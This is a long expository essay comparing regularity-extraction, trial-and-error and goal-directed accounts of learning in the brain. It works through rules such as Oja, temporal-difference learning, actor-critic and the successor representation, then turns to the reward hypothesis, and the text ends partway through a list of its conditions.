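# Is Learning in the Brain Regularity Extraction, Trial and Error, or Goal-Seeking?

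## What the dispute is about

Learning is the lasting change that experience makes in what an animal can do or expect. Neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers describe that change in three main ways. Some describe it as regularity extraction, in which the brain picks up, from exposure alone, which events occur together or follow one another. Others describe it as trial and error, in which an animal varies its actions and repeats those that bring reward. Still others describe it as goal-seeking, in which an animal acts to bring about outcomes it wants and learns whatever helps it do so. Few researchers deny that brains do something that fits each description. The dispute is about which description is basic and how much of the brain's learning it covers.

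In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran groups of rats through a maze once a day. One group found no food for the first ten days, then found food in the end box on the eleventh. On the twelfth day, these rats ran the maze as well as rats that had found food there every day. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure, Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout without reward but did not use that knowledge until there was food to reach.

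On the regularity account, the rat did most of its learning in the first ten days. It learned where the turns led and which corridors were dead ends, and on day eleven it also learned that the end box held food. On a strict trial-and-error account, the learning that matters began on day eleven, because until then no turn had been rewarded more than any other. A defender of that account has to explain how one meal had the same effect as eleven, perhaps by finding small rewards in the earlier runs, such as release from the maze. On the goal-seeking account, the rat did learn the layout early, but that explains only part of its behavior on day twelve. The rat now took its turns because it wanted food and expected them to lead there.

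Regularity extraction is learning which events go together or follow one another, driven by the input rather than by reward. Researchers also call it statistical or unsupervised learning. *Where learning paths meet* (Ferrari, de Lange and Akrami, 2026) points out that it can happen without a task, and often without any intention to learn. Trial-and-error learning requires the animal to act, because it consists of varying actions and changing their future likelihood according to what followed them. Goal-directed action depends on a represented outcome, the current value of that outcome, and the belief that the action will bring it about. *Actions and Habits* (2018), a chapter on the psychology of learned action, treats desire for the outcome and belief about the action as separate criteria, and habits do not meet both.

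*Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) gives an example that separates trial and error from goal-seeking. A student goes to the campus cafeteria for lunch and finds a stand with samples from a new café across campus, which are much better than the cafeteria's own food. The next day, a student who relies on a stored record of which actions were rewarded will return to the cafeteria, because the last visit ended well, while one who consults a mental map of the campus will walk to the café. Researchers call the first strategy model-free because it learns values (the total future reward expected from a state or an action) directly from experience. They call the second model-based because it learns how events lead to one another and computes values from that. The map may itself come from regularity extraction, so a goal-seeking account can need the regularity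 account as a component.

These positions go back a century or more. Edward Thorndike, who studied cats escaping from boxes, proposed the law of effect, which says that animals are more likely to repeat actions that lead to satisfying outcomes. In the 1940s Clark Hull built a general theory on a similar idea, that a response grows stronger when it is followed by relief of a bodily need such as hunger. Tolman disagreed and argued in 1948 that rats form cognitive maps, which they can consult when they have reason to. Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that the connection between two neurons strengthens when one repeatedly helps to fire the other, a rule with no term for reward. James and Eleanor Gibson wrote in 1955 about perceptual learning, in which organisms become sensitive to information already present in their sensory input. Ferrari and colleagues trace present-day research on statistical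 learning to the Gibsons. Meanwhile, researchers combined Thorndike's approach with the mathematics of optimal decisions. In the 1990s, recordings from dopamine neurons linked the combined theory to the brain, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on reinforcement learning.

### Three senses of "goal"

Much of the dispute over whether the learning brain has goals comes from different meanings of the word "goal". It can mean a learning objective, which is a quantity that an observer can describe a learning rule as improving, even if nothing in the learner represents that quantity. It can mean an outcome that the animal represents and that controls what it does. Or it can mean an aim that a person states or, when asked, accepts as their own.

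Experiments on headless insects show that a learner can be described as having an objective without evidence that it represents the objective or can state it. G. A. Horridge found that decapitated cockroaches and locusts can still learn from the consequences of a leg's position, and later experimenters got the same result from a leg connected only to an isolated ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells. In a typical version, one leg receives a shock whenever it extends far enough to touch a salt solution. A second leg, from another animal, receives the same shocks at the same moments, whatever its position. When the experimenters then test the legs separately, the leg whose position had controlled the shock stays clear of the solution more often. An observer can fairly describe this preparation as learning to reduce shock, although a ganglion cannot state a goal. Some biologists call the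 result a memory linking response and outcome, but the comparison establishes only that consequences altered later posture. To show that a represented outcome controls the leg, experimenters would also have to show that the response depends on how bad the shock currently is.

In other cases, an outcome and its present value do control the action, even though the animal cannot state an aim. For example, a rat may stop pressing a lever because the food it delivers has since made the rat ill. The animal doesn't have to be learning at the time, since a rat that learned a maze last month can use that knowledge to reach food today. A person can also have an aim, in the sense of sincerely stating it, without the aim controlling what they do. The student might say that lunch will be at the new café from now on, then walk to the cafeteria at noon out of habit.

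Researchers do not always mark these differences. Ferrari and colleagues call reinforcement learning as a whole "fundamentally goal-directed", and they also give statistical learning a goal, learning how the world is structured. In both cases the goal is a learning objective. In *Actions and Habits*, a habit does not count as goal-directed, even if rewards built it. The claim that the learning brain has no goals, and that goals belong only to a self the brain has learned to model, is easiest to accept for aims people say they have. The rat at the lever makes it harder to extend the claim to represented outcomes.

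### A weak and a strong regularity thesis

The view that the brain is "really" a regularity extractor covers two claims. The weak regularity thesis holds that input statistics, not reward, drive most of the lasting change in the brain. It allows for reward learning as a separate process, and its supporters look for learning and changed connections that occur without reward. But "most" is ambiguous, because counting altered synapses, things known, or things done could give three different answers.

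Goals might also affect which regularities an animal learns. Ferrari and colleagues argue that learning every salient regularity would be wasteful, so something must determine which ones are worth keeping. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) develops a computational account in which goals and the learner's representations of the world shape each other. If that account is right, what a rat registers on an unrewarded run depends partly on its goals, which it could have even when there is no food. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) argues that cognitive neuroscience recognises the role of goals less clearly than social and organisational psychology do.

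The strong regularity thesis holds that reward learning is just another case of extracting regularities. A rat that finds food in the end box and a rat that finds a draught there would learn the same kind of fact in the same way, and the food would affect only what the rat did next. *Two engines of learning* (2026), in which the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a research institute, presents the review by Ferrari and colleagues, reports that some researchers see no difference between statistical and reinforcement learning and propose a single mechanism for both. Athena Akrami, who co-wrote the review, replies there that the aims differ. She argues that statistical learning builds models of the world even with no task at hand, while reinforcement learning is a control problem in which any model serves a specific action.

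Her reply is a reason not to treat the two as the same achievement. It is a weaker objection to a shared mechanism, because one rule for adjusting synapses could achieve both. The step from knowledge to movement is a harder problem for the strong thesis. A rat may know that the left turn leads to food and the right turn leads to a draught, but those two facts alone don't make it turn left. A defender of the thesis must either argue that this step isn't part of learning or show that it also comes from extracting a regularity.

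Neither thesis implies the other. If reward accounted for a small share of the brain's changes but worked by a rule of its own, the weak thesis would be true and the strong one false. If all learning were regularity extraction but food and pain supplied most of the regularities, only the strong thesis would be true. Some researchers would instead treat regularity extraction as a form of reward learning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a debate in artificial intelligence over whether any learning problem becomes a reinforcement learning problem once someone chooses a suitable reward function.

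### The parts of the brain

Neurons act on one another at junctions called synapses. Plasticity is change in the strength of synapses, and most theories of learning attribute much of memory to it. Under a rule like Hebb's, the change in a synapse depends only on the activity of the two cells it connects. Computational neuroscientists also study rules that add a third factor, such as a chemical signal of reward. *Spike-Based Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Space* reviews how the two families of rules relate. At the scale of cells, much of the dispute is about how often the third factor matters and what information it carries.

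The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, with areas for the senses, movement and planning. Its sensory areas adapt to the statistics of their input and often respond less to expected events than to unexpected ones.

The hippocampus lies beneath the cortex at the side of the brain. It receives input from several senses and combines information over longer periods than the early sensory areas do, so it is well suited to linking a sound with a sight, or a place with what comes after it.

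The basal ganglia are clusters of neurons deep in the brain that form loops with the cortex and help select actions. Most of their input arrives at the striatum, and many researchers believe neurons there encode values.

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain release dopamine in the striatum and parts of the cortex. Their brief bursts of firing resemble a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward previously expected. Dopamine affects plasticity at the synapses from cortex to striatum.

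The evidence only partly supports a division in which the cortex and hippocampus handle regularities and the basal ganglia handle reward. Ferrari and colleagues cite human studies in which activity in the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, follows a state prediction error, the difference between the event that occurred and the event expected, regardless of value. They regard it as an open question whether dopamine has a role in statistical learning.

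### Three uses of "reinforcement learning"

In computing, reinforcement learning (RL) refers to a class of problems and the methods for solving them. A learner takes actions, receives a single number called reward, and learns to make the total as large as possible. Psychologists use the term for the strengthening of behaviour by its consequences. Neuroscientists use it for the circuits thought to do this, chiefly the loops between cortex and basal ganglia together with the dopamine neurons.

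Eckstein, Wilbrecht and Collins (2021) show in *What do reinforcement learning models measure?* that the three do not coincide. Dopamine helps control movement, which need not involve learning from reward. Working memory, which holds information in mind for a short time, helps people learn from reward, but it relies on the prefrontal cortex and lies outside the usual "RL network".

Data from 187 participants of different ages show how the confusion can mislead researchers. The participants learned from feedback which response went with each stimulus. Fitting a standard RL model to the blocks with three stimuli suggested that the learning rate did not change with age, but fitting it to the blocks with five suggested that the rate rose. The conflict disappeared when the researchers added working memory to the model, because the standard model had attributed learning from working memory to RL.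 Working memory accounted for most of the learning with three stimuli, and its capacity did not vary with age. RL contributed more with five stimuli, and its learning rate rose with age.

"The brain learns by reinforcement" can mean at least three things. In psychology, it means that animals tend to repeat actions that were rewarded, which hardly anyone disputes. In computing, it means that the brain works to maximise a sum of future rewards, which is a far bolder hypothesis. In neuroscience, it means that a particular circuit involving the striatum does the learning, although an isolated insect leg can learn from consequences without a striatum. Thorndike's psychological claim can be true even if the brain does not maximise reward.

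The meaning of "reward" shifts in the same way. In the theory, a reward is a number, but in experiments it is something an animal will work for, such as water. Water is worth more to a thirsty rat than to a sated one, so the number must depend on the animal's state as well as on the water. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cognition researchers usually take the animal's states, actions and rewards for granted, although different definitions of them lead to extremely different behaviour.

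### What "better described as" means

David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed that understanding an information-processing system requires answers at distinct levels. As *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* describes them, the computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers its representations and the steps that transform them, and the implementation level covers its physical parts. For the rat in the maze, the computational question is whether it was modelling its surroundings or finding a way to food. The algorithmic question is whether it stored a layout or a value for each turn. The implementation question is which synapses changed, and whether dopamine was necessary. Reinforcement learning is often presented as a leading example of this scheme because it offers a theory of reward optimisation, procedures that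 carry it out and brain signals that resemble those procedures. But Niv and Langdon (2016), in *Reinforcement learning with Marr*, find open questions at every level.

Whether learning is "better described as" regularity extraction, trial and error or goal-seeking is first a computational-level question, about which account of what the brain learns, and for what purpose, explains the most. Learning objectives belong at that level. A represented outcome belongs at the algorithmic level, because the claim is that the animal's procedure for choosing an action uses it. The strong regularity thesis spans levels, because its supporters infer a shared description from a shared mechanism.

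More than one computational description can fit the same animal. The rat, for example, may have modelled the maze for ten days and sought food on the twelfth. Choosing between descriptions therefore takes evidence about the brain's procedures and tissue, and behaviour alone is a poor guide to procedure. Eckstein and colleagues note that for any model that fits an animal's choices, infinitely many other algorithms would fit them equally well. Collins and Cockburn describe how a learner that merely stores values can look like a planner if it also has a good memory for context, and how a planner that searches the wrong map or fails to update its goal can look habitual.

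## The learning rules side by side

An experimenter can tell an animal that plans from one that follows stored values only in a situation where the two procedures give different results. Finding such a situation requires writing both procedures out. A learning rule is an equation for how a stored number, such as the strength of a synapse, a probability or a value, changes after an experience.

In this example, a thirsty rat hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets water. The water is worth 1, while the tone and the light are worth nothing in themselves. The learning rate, written α, is 0.5, so each experience moves the old estimate halfway to the new evidence. Future reward counts in full, and every estimate starts at 0.

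### Learning from the input alone

Hebb's idea applies to a neuron that adds up its inputs. If x is the activity of one input, w the strength of its synapse and y the neuron's output, the rule is

Δw = αxy

where Δ means "change in". Lecture slides from MIT show the rule's drawback, which is that the overall size of the weights can only grow.

Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, dealt with this by adding a term for forgetting:

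Δw = αy(x − yw)

The more strongly the neuron responds, the more strength each synapse loses. Oja suggested a physical reason: a neuron's synapses compete for something in limited supply, such as receptor molecules. He also proved that, if the learning rate is small and shrinks over time, the weights settle on the principal component of the input, the weighted combination of inputs that varies most. When the input is one fixed pattern plus random noise, the neuron becomes a detector for that pattern.

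In the rat, suppose that only the light can make a certain neuron fire, that the tone's cell is still active when it does, and that both activities are 1. Plain Hebbian learning gives the connection from the tone's cell to this neuron a strength of 1 after two trials and 50 after a hundred. Oja's rule gives it a strength of 0.5 after one trial and 0.75 after two, and the strength levels off at 1. If the tone later sounds without the light, the neuron's activity, y, is 0 and the connection doesn't change. The connection therefore reflects how often the tone was on when the light appeared, which can differ from how often the light followed the tone. Usefulness has no effect either, so if the hum of a ventilation fan varies more than anything else the neuron receives, the neuron will come to respond to the fan.

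Chunking models also work without reward, but they store groups of events. Ferrari and colleagues cite PARSER, a model of how listeners find words in running speech. Events that occur together leave a memory trace, repetition strengthens the trace, and it fades in between. In a bare version, the strength u of a chunk changes like this:

u ← u + g when the chunk occurs, and u ← u − f in each gap between trials

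With a gain g of 0.5 and a loss f of 0.1, the chunk "tone, light, water" has a strength of 0.9 just after the second trial. The model makes no prediction, so there is no prediction error. Forgetting removes groups that occurred together by chance. In this simple version, though, strength depends on how often and how recently a group occurred, so a common but unreliable pairing can end up stronger than a rare but perfectly reliable one.

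A learner can instead estimate how likely each event is to follow another. Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*, set this kind of learning, driven by the state prediction error, against learning driven by the reward prediction error. If T(s, s′) is the estimated probability that s′ follows s, then after s′ occurs

T(s, s′) ← T(s, s′) + α[1 − T(s, s′)]

The part in square brackets is the state prediction error. It is large when the event was unexpected and zero when the learner was certain of it. The version in *Proselfs depend more on model-based than model-free learning in a non-social probabilistic state-transition task* also multiplies by 1 − α the estimate for every event that did not occur.

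The estimates for tone to light and for light to water are both 0.5 after one trial and 0.75 after two. If the experimenter pairs tone with light but leaves out the water, the tone-to-light estimate still reaches 0.75, because the equation has no term for reward.

The connection under Oja's rule took the same two values, 0.5 and 0.75, although no part of that neuron compared a prediction with an event. Ferrari and colleagues point out that statistical learning with errors and statistical learning without them differ in mechanism but can have the same mathematics. Finding that learning slows as events become familiar is therefore not enough to establish that there is an error signal.

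### Learning how much reward to expect

The Rescorla-Wagner rule dates from 1972 and describes how cues acquire value. If R is the reward on a trial and ΣV is the combined value of all the cues present, then each cue changes by the same rule:

V(cue) ← V(cue) + α(R − ΣV)

Because the cues share one error, they compete. Suppose the light alone has come to predict the water fully, with a value of 1, and the experimenter then adds a buzzer. The error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the buzzer gains no value, a result psychologists call blocking.

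The rule uses only the amount of reward, not what the reward is. *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans*, for example, sets R to 1 for any food, sweet or salty, delivered on the left or the right. A learner with that coding can expect food but not specifically salty food. The paper uses a separate model, with state prediction errors, for expectations about the food's sensory properties.

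Time within a trial is another difficulty. If the tone and the light count as one compound cue, each gains 0.5 on the first trial, so together they predict the water exactly and learning stops. If they count as separate events, the light reaches 0.75 after two trials, but the tone never rises above 0 because the light, not a reward, comes immediately after it.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning removes this difficulty. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, starts from a fact about true values. The value of the present moment must equal the reward received now plus the value of the next moment. When a learner's estimates break this equality, the size of the mismatch is the error:

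δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here r is the reward received on leaving state s, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor that makes distant rewards count for less. In the example, γ is 1.

On the first trial, the tone leads to a light that has no value yet, so the tone's value stays at 0. The light leads to water, so the error is 1 and the light's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the tone leads to a light worth 0.5, so the tone's value rises to 0.25. The error at the water is now 0.5, and the light's value rises to 0.75. Value moves back from the water by one event per trial, and the error moves back with it. This pattern led researchers to identify brief changes in dopamine firing with δ.

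If the experimenter leaves out the water, every error is zero, so TD learning stores nothing about the tone and the light, even if they follow each other a thousand times.

Now suppose that after the two trials the rat drinks its fill elsewhere, so the water is worth nothing to it. The stored values stay at 0.75 for the light and 0.25 for the tone until new experience changes them. On the next trial, the tone's value wrongly rises to 0.5 because the light that follows it still has its old value. The light's value then falls to 0.375 when the worthless water arrives, and the tone's value starts to fall on the trial after that.

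No action appears in any of this. TD learning is the standard account of learning from reward, yet in this form it is pure prediction and could take place in an animal that never moves. To act on state values, a learner must also know which action leads to which state. Q-learning avoids that requirement by storing a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

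The term "max" selects the best action available in the next state, whether or not the learner takes it. A related rule, SARSA, uses the action the learner actually takes. Jensen compared Q-learning and SARSA on a simulated grid where the shortest route to a goal runs along a cliff edge, with learners that moved at random 30% of the time. The Q-learning learners came to favour the edge, which is the best route for a learner that never moves at random, while the SARSA learners kept a safe distance.

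### Learning what to do

For trial and error proper, suppose the rat now gets water only if it presses a lever while the light is on. A policy, π(a|s), is the probability of taking action a in state s, and θ is an adjustable number that sets it. The simplest policy-gradient rule, known as REINFORCE, is

θ ← θ + αG × ∇log π(a|s)

where G is the total reward that followed the action. The last term is a slope that gives the direction in which θ must move to make the chosen action more likely. A large reward produces a large step in that direction. If θ starts at 0 and the rat is equally likely to press or not, one rewarded press raises the probability of pressing from 0.5 to 0.56, and a second raises it to 0.62.

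In an actor-critic learner, the critic learns state values by TD, and the actor adjusts the policy using the critic's error δ in place of G. The first rewarded press has the same effect as before. By the second, the critic's estimate is already 0.5, so the error is only 0.5 and the probability rises to 0.59. An action becomes more likely when it turns out better than expected and less likely when worse. Jensen notes that comparing outcomes with expectations makes learning less erratic without changing its average direction. He also describes a long-standing proposal that the upper part of the striatum is the actor and the lower part the critic.

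Because REINFORCE stores no values, some researchers have recommended it as a model of animals that learn without representing value. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (Fox and Loewenstein, 2025) disagrees, pointing out that G is itself an estimate of the action's value from a single sample. The learner can discard this estimate after using it, but cannot learn without it. Suppose the rat must press during the tone to bring on the light. That press earns nothing immediately, so a rule that used only immediate reward would never strengthen it. Fox and Loewenstein say that immediate reward is enough when a choice has no later consequences, as in many experiments, which may be why the point is easy to miss. Their argument shows that something must evaluate long-run success if an animal is maximising long-run reward, but it does not show that animals do maximise it.

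Both rules require the rat to press the lever at least once. Until then, the actor cannot learn what the lever does, even if the rat watches another animal use it.

The brain might also attach values to actions directly, as in Q-learning. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* (Colas, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) describes a task designed to distinguish Q-learning from actor-critic learning. An actor-critic learner compares the result with the value of the state, regardless of the action taken, while a Q-learner compares it with the value of that action.

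### Planning from learned transitions

A planner computes value when it needs it, from the transition estimates and the stored worth of each outcome:

V(s) = Σ T(s, s′)[r(s′) + V(s′)]

The sum runs over everything that might come next, and r(s′) is the worth of arriving there. When there are several actions to choose from, the planner does the same calculation for each and takes the largest result. After two trials the light is worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, the same as under TD. The tone is worth 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, more than twice the TD figure, because the rat learned both links at the same time from the first trial and the planner only has to multiply them.

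When the water becomes worthless, r(water) drops to 0 and so does the value of the tone. The rat must have found out that it no longer wants water, but it doesn't need to go through the tone and the light again.

Planning many steps ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. Jensen describes compromises, such as searching a few steps ahead and then using stored values to estimate what comes after. Planning is more a way of using knowledge than of gaining it, and the instruction to prefer the larger total reward is built into the procedure.

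### The successor representation

Peter Dayan proposed in 1993 that a learner could store how often it expects to visit each state in future. This is the successor representation. If M(s, s′) is the expected number of later visits to s′ from s, then for every possible s′

M(s, s′) ← M(s, s′) + α[1(next = s′) + γM(next, s′) − M(s, s′)]

where "next" is the state that actually follows s, and 1(next = s′) equals 1 if that state is s′ and 0 otherwise. (Jensen's version also counts the present state as a visit.) This is the TD rule with visits in place of rewards. To find the value of a state, the learner multiplies the expected visits to each later state by what that state is worth and adds up the results:

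V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)r(s′)

After two trials, the learner expects 0.75 visits to water from the light and 0.25 from the tone. If water is worth 1, these numbers are also the values of the light and the tone, and they equal TD's values. Without water, the learner still learns to expect 0.75 visits to the light after a tone, while TD learns nothing. When the water becomes worthless, both values drop to 0 immediately, as they do for a planner.

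A planner and a learner with the successor representation respond differently when a link in the chain changes. Suppose that, after the two trials, the light comes on once without the tone and no water follows. The planner halves its estimate for light to water, from 0.75 to 0.375, and the value of the tone immediately drops to about 0.28. The learner with the successor representation also halves the visits to water it expects from the light. But it stores the visits expected from the tone as a separate number, which stays at 0.25 until the tone sounds again.

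The successor representation therefore lies between the two families. It keeps the value of outcomes separate from the structure of the world, as a planner does, but like TD it stores long-run totals that need no search and go out of date. The totals also depend on past habits. Jensen simulated a learner that had settled on turning right at the start of a small grid. When a large reward appeared in the bottom left corner, the learner kept turning right, because its old policy had hardly ever led to that corner and so it expected almost no visits there.

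Jensen cites two findings in favour of the successor representation. People adapt more readily when rewards change than when transitions do, as it predicts. It also explains some properties of hippocampal place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. If such a cell's firing reflects how soon and how often the animal can expect to reach that spot, the firing should change when a new barrier blocks the way, and it does.

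The rules differ in what they need and in what they leave out, however long training goes on.

| Rule | Reward signal | Action | Error signal | What it can never learn by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian, with Oja's term | No | No | No | What anything is worth |
| Chunking | No | No | No | What anything is worth |
| Transition learning | No | No | State prediction error | Which outcome to prefer |
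| Rescorla-Wagner | Yes | No | Reward prediction error | Which reward is coming, or that one cue leads to another |
| TD | Yes | No | Reward prediction error | Regularities that never lead to reward |
| Policy gradient (REINFORCE) | Yes | Yes | No | The effect of an action never tried |
| Actor-critic | Yes | Yes | Reward prediction error | The effect of an action never tried |
| Planning | Stored worth of outcomes | Only to choose | Only to learn transitions | Anything missing from its stored model |
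| Successor representation | Only to compute values | No | Error in expected visits | Which outcome to prefer |

### O'Reilly's account of the neocortex

These equations deal with one neuron or a short list of states. The neocortex, the part of the cortex that only mammals have, contains many layers of neurons, and when it makes a mistake, some process must determine which synapses to change. Artificial neural networks solve this problem with error backpropagation, which traces an error back through the layers and adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to the error. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) argues that the neocortex achieves nearly the same result by constantly predicting its next input, in cycles of about 200 milliseconds.

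1. Neurons in many higher cortical areas send numerous inputs of ordinary strength to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus deep in the brain. Together they produce a pattern of activity there that serves as a prediction.
2. Every 100 to 200 milliseconds, certain neurons in lower cortical areas fire a burst. Each has an unusually strong connection to the pulvinar, so the burst replaces the prediction with a pattern that reflects what actually happened.
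3. The pulvinar sends both patterns, one after the other, back to the areas that made the prediction.
4. Cortical areas excite one another in both directions, so the shift from prediction to outcome alters activity throughout the network.
5. Each synapse changes according to how activity on its two sides changed between the prediction and the outcome.

The rule for the last step is

Δw = α(x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻)

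where the minus signs mark activity during the prediction and the plus signs mark activity during the outcome. Suppose the tone's cell stays active at 1 throughout. On the first trial, the light's neuron is silent during the prediction and fires at 1 when the light appears, so the connection grows to 0.5. On the second, the prediction already brings the neuron to 0.5, and the connection grows to 0.75. These are the figures that the state prediction error gave, but here no neuron carries an error. The error exists only as a change over time. In predictive coding, the better-known theory of cortical prediction, separate neurons signal the error, and O'Reilly argues that there is little evidence for the segregated pathways this would require.

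The rule contains no reward, so it is a form of regularity extraction. O'Reilly contrasts it with Hebbian learning, which he rejects because he thinks it picks up only local statistics of co-activation and could not train a deep network. He also allows for other kinds of learning, including rapid changes in the cortex's output neurons and dopamine-driven learning in the basal ganglia.

In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), including O'Reilly, tested the last step in slices of mouse hippocampus. They stimulated the inputs to one neuron for 200 milliseconds at a time, at 25 or 50 pulses a second in each 100-millisecond half, while driving the neuron itself weakly or strongly to match. After ten repetitions, they measured the strength of the connection for over half an hour.

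| First half, then second half | Strength 30–35 minutes later (before = 1) | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 25, then 50 | 1.42 | 12 |
| 50, then 25 | 0.73 | 18 |
| 25 throughout | 1.12 | 12 |
| 50 throughout | 1.09 | 11 |

Neither steady condition produced a significant change. A Hebbian rule based on total activity predicts the most strengthening for a steady 50, and it cannot explain why the rising and falling patterns had opposite effects despite containing the same amount of activity. The result is good evidence that these synapses can respond to change over time. However, it comes from young hippocampal tissue, and the experimenters imposed the activity, so nothing in the slice was predicting anything. They also always changed both sides of the synapse together, so they did not test the separate roles of x and y.

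The rest of the account is less well supported. Anatomists have established that the pulvinar receives two very different kinds of input, but O'Reilly interprets one as carrying predictions and the other outcomes. The chemistry is a conjecture. Two enzymes, CaMKII and DAPK1, compete to strengthen or weaken a synapse, and both respond to the same calcium signal. If CaMKII responded faster, the balance between them would track whether activity was rising or falling. O'Reilly states this only conditionally, and Jang and colleagues state that the molecular basis is still unknown.

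His main argument for backpropagation is that no other algorithm has trained artificial networks to comparable ability. This makes backpropagation a reasonable hypothesis about the cortex, but evolution could have found a method that engineers have not, or one that works well enough for animals but scales badly in computers. Behavioural evidence also poses a difficulty. Under the simple form of the account above, once the light fully predicts an event, activity no longer changes when the event arrives, so an added buzzer should not become associated with the event, even where no reward is involved. However, Ferrari and colleagues cite a human study in which earlier associations did not block the incidental learning of new ones.

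### Predictions that differ

Small changes to the tone, light and water are enough to separate most of the rules.

| Test | One result, and the rules that predict it | Another result, and the rules that predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Pair tone and light without water, then train light and water alone, then sound the tone | The tone has value: planning | The tone has none: TD, and the successor representation unless the light itself has gained worth |
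| After training, make the water worthless and sound the tone | Its value falls at once: planning, successor representation | Its value waits for new trials: TD |
| After training, show the light without water, then sound the tone | Its value falls at once: planning | Its value waits for new trials: TD, successor representation |
| Replace the water with another drink of equal worth | An error occurs: transition learning, O'Reilly's rule | No error occurs: Rescorla-Wagner, TD |
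| Train the light fully, then add a buzzer | The rat learns about the buzzer: transition learning with a separate estimate for each cue | The buzzer gains nothing: Rescorla-Wagner, O'Reilly's rule in its simple form |
| Follow one tone with the light on 20 of 40 trials, and another on 10 of 10 | The commoner pair is stronger: chunking with slow forgetting | The more reliable pair is stronger: transition learning |
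| After training, sound the tone repeatedly without the light | The link weakens: transition learning, O'Reilly's rule | The link holds: Oja's rule, if only the light drives the neuron |
| Give two levers fixed but unequal payoffs, and train until values settle while the rat still uses both | Errors continue when each lever pays: actor-critic | Errors disappear: Q-learning |
| Drive both sides of a synapse at a steady high rate | It strengthens: Hebbian learning based on total activity | It stays the same: O'Reilly's rule |

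## Whether one description can absorb the other

The learning rules above differ, but they could all serve one purpose. One general theory holds that all learning serves reward. On this view, a rat learns which event follows which only because that knowledge eventually brings it water. Another theory treats even the pursuit of reward as a form of prediction. In that theory, the rat drinks because it expects its body to be well supplied with water and acts to make the expectation come true.

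### The case for reward

Richard Sutton, the computer scientist who developed temporal-difference learning, also proposed the reward hypothesis, which states that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single number the learner receives over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's unstated assumptions and recommends relaxing it.

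The reward hypothesis is about goals, and *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) extends it to abilities. To keep its hunger as low as possible, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and bluff rivals who might steal them. On this view, perception, memory and planning all serve one goal. Silver and colleagues think this explains why an animal has an ability, whereas a theory that gives vision its own goal of sorting objects only describes what vision does.

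"Reward Is Enough" argues that one simple reward in a rich environment will produce many abilities that nobody rewarded directly. This is stronger than saying that a designer could get any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, which the paper concedes would make the claim empty. Many different rewards should also produce similar abilities. For example, a squirrel that minimised pain instead of hunger would still need to see and climb.

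Silver and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ended. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, although no one rewarded either. But Go has exact rules and a program can play it many times, whereas a squirrel has only one life in which to learn. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that they argue from consistency instead of offering specific evidence. For animals, the objection is fair, because a squirrel's memory for nuts is consistent with reward maximisation but also with a brain that learns the layout of any place the squirrel visits.

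The hypothesis also doesn't specify how the learning happens. Silver and colleagues allow a learner to split its task into parts, such as learning a model of the world, and they allow for innate knowledge, as in a newborn gazelle that runs from a lion. A squirrel could therefore learn about its wood from exposure alone, and this would be consistent with the hypothesis as long as that learning helps it eat.

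When Patel interviewed him in *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton argued that animals have basic learning processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control, but none for imitation. He said that animals see what happens and what follows from their actions, but nobody shows them the correct action. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without a model to copy, and squirrels learn without schooling. Drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on culture, Patel replied that no one in the Arctic could work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to the learning that people share with other animals.

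Sutton described a learner with a policy, a value function, a way of working out its current situation, and a model of what its actions lead to. Patel asked whether reward could carry enough information to teach all this. Sutton replied that animals learn from all their sensations, and that the model of the world is "not learned from reward". This comes close to the weak regularity thesis, because it attributes much of an animal's knowledge to a process that reward doesn't drive. But Sutton keeps reward as the standard of success. He told Patel that a system that only predicts has no goal, because predicting events doesn't influence them.

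### Which goals a reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the reward hypothesis is true. They define a goal as a set of preferences among possible histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and among gambles over those histories. They proved that a reward based only on the latest observation and action can express such a goal if, and only if, the preferences meet five conditions:

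1. Completeness: given any two gambles, the learner prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: a learner that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence: mixing the same third prospect into both gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change which one the learner prefers.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
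5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event.

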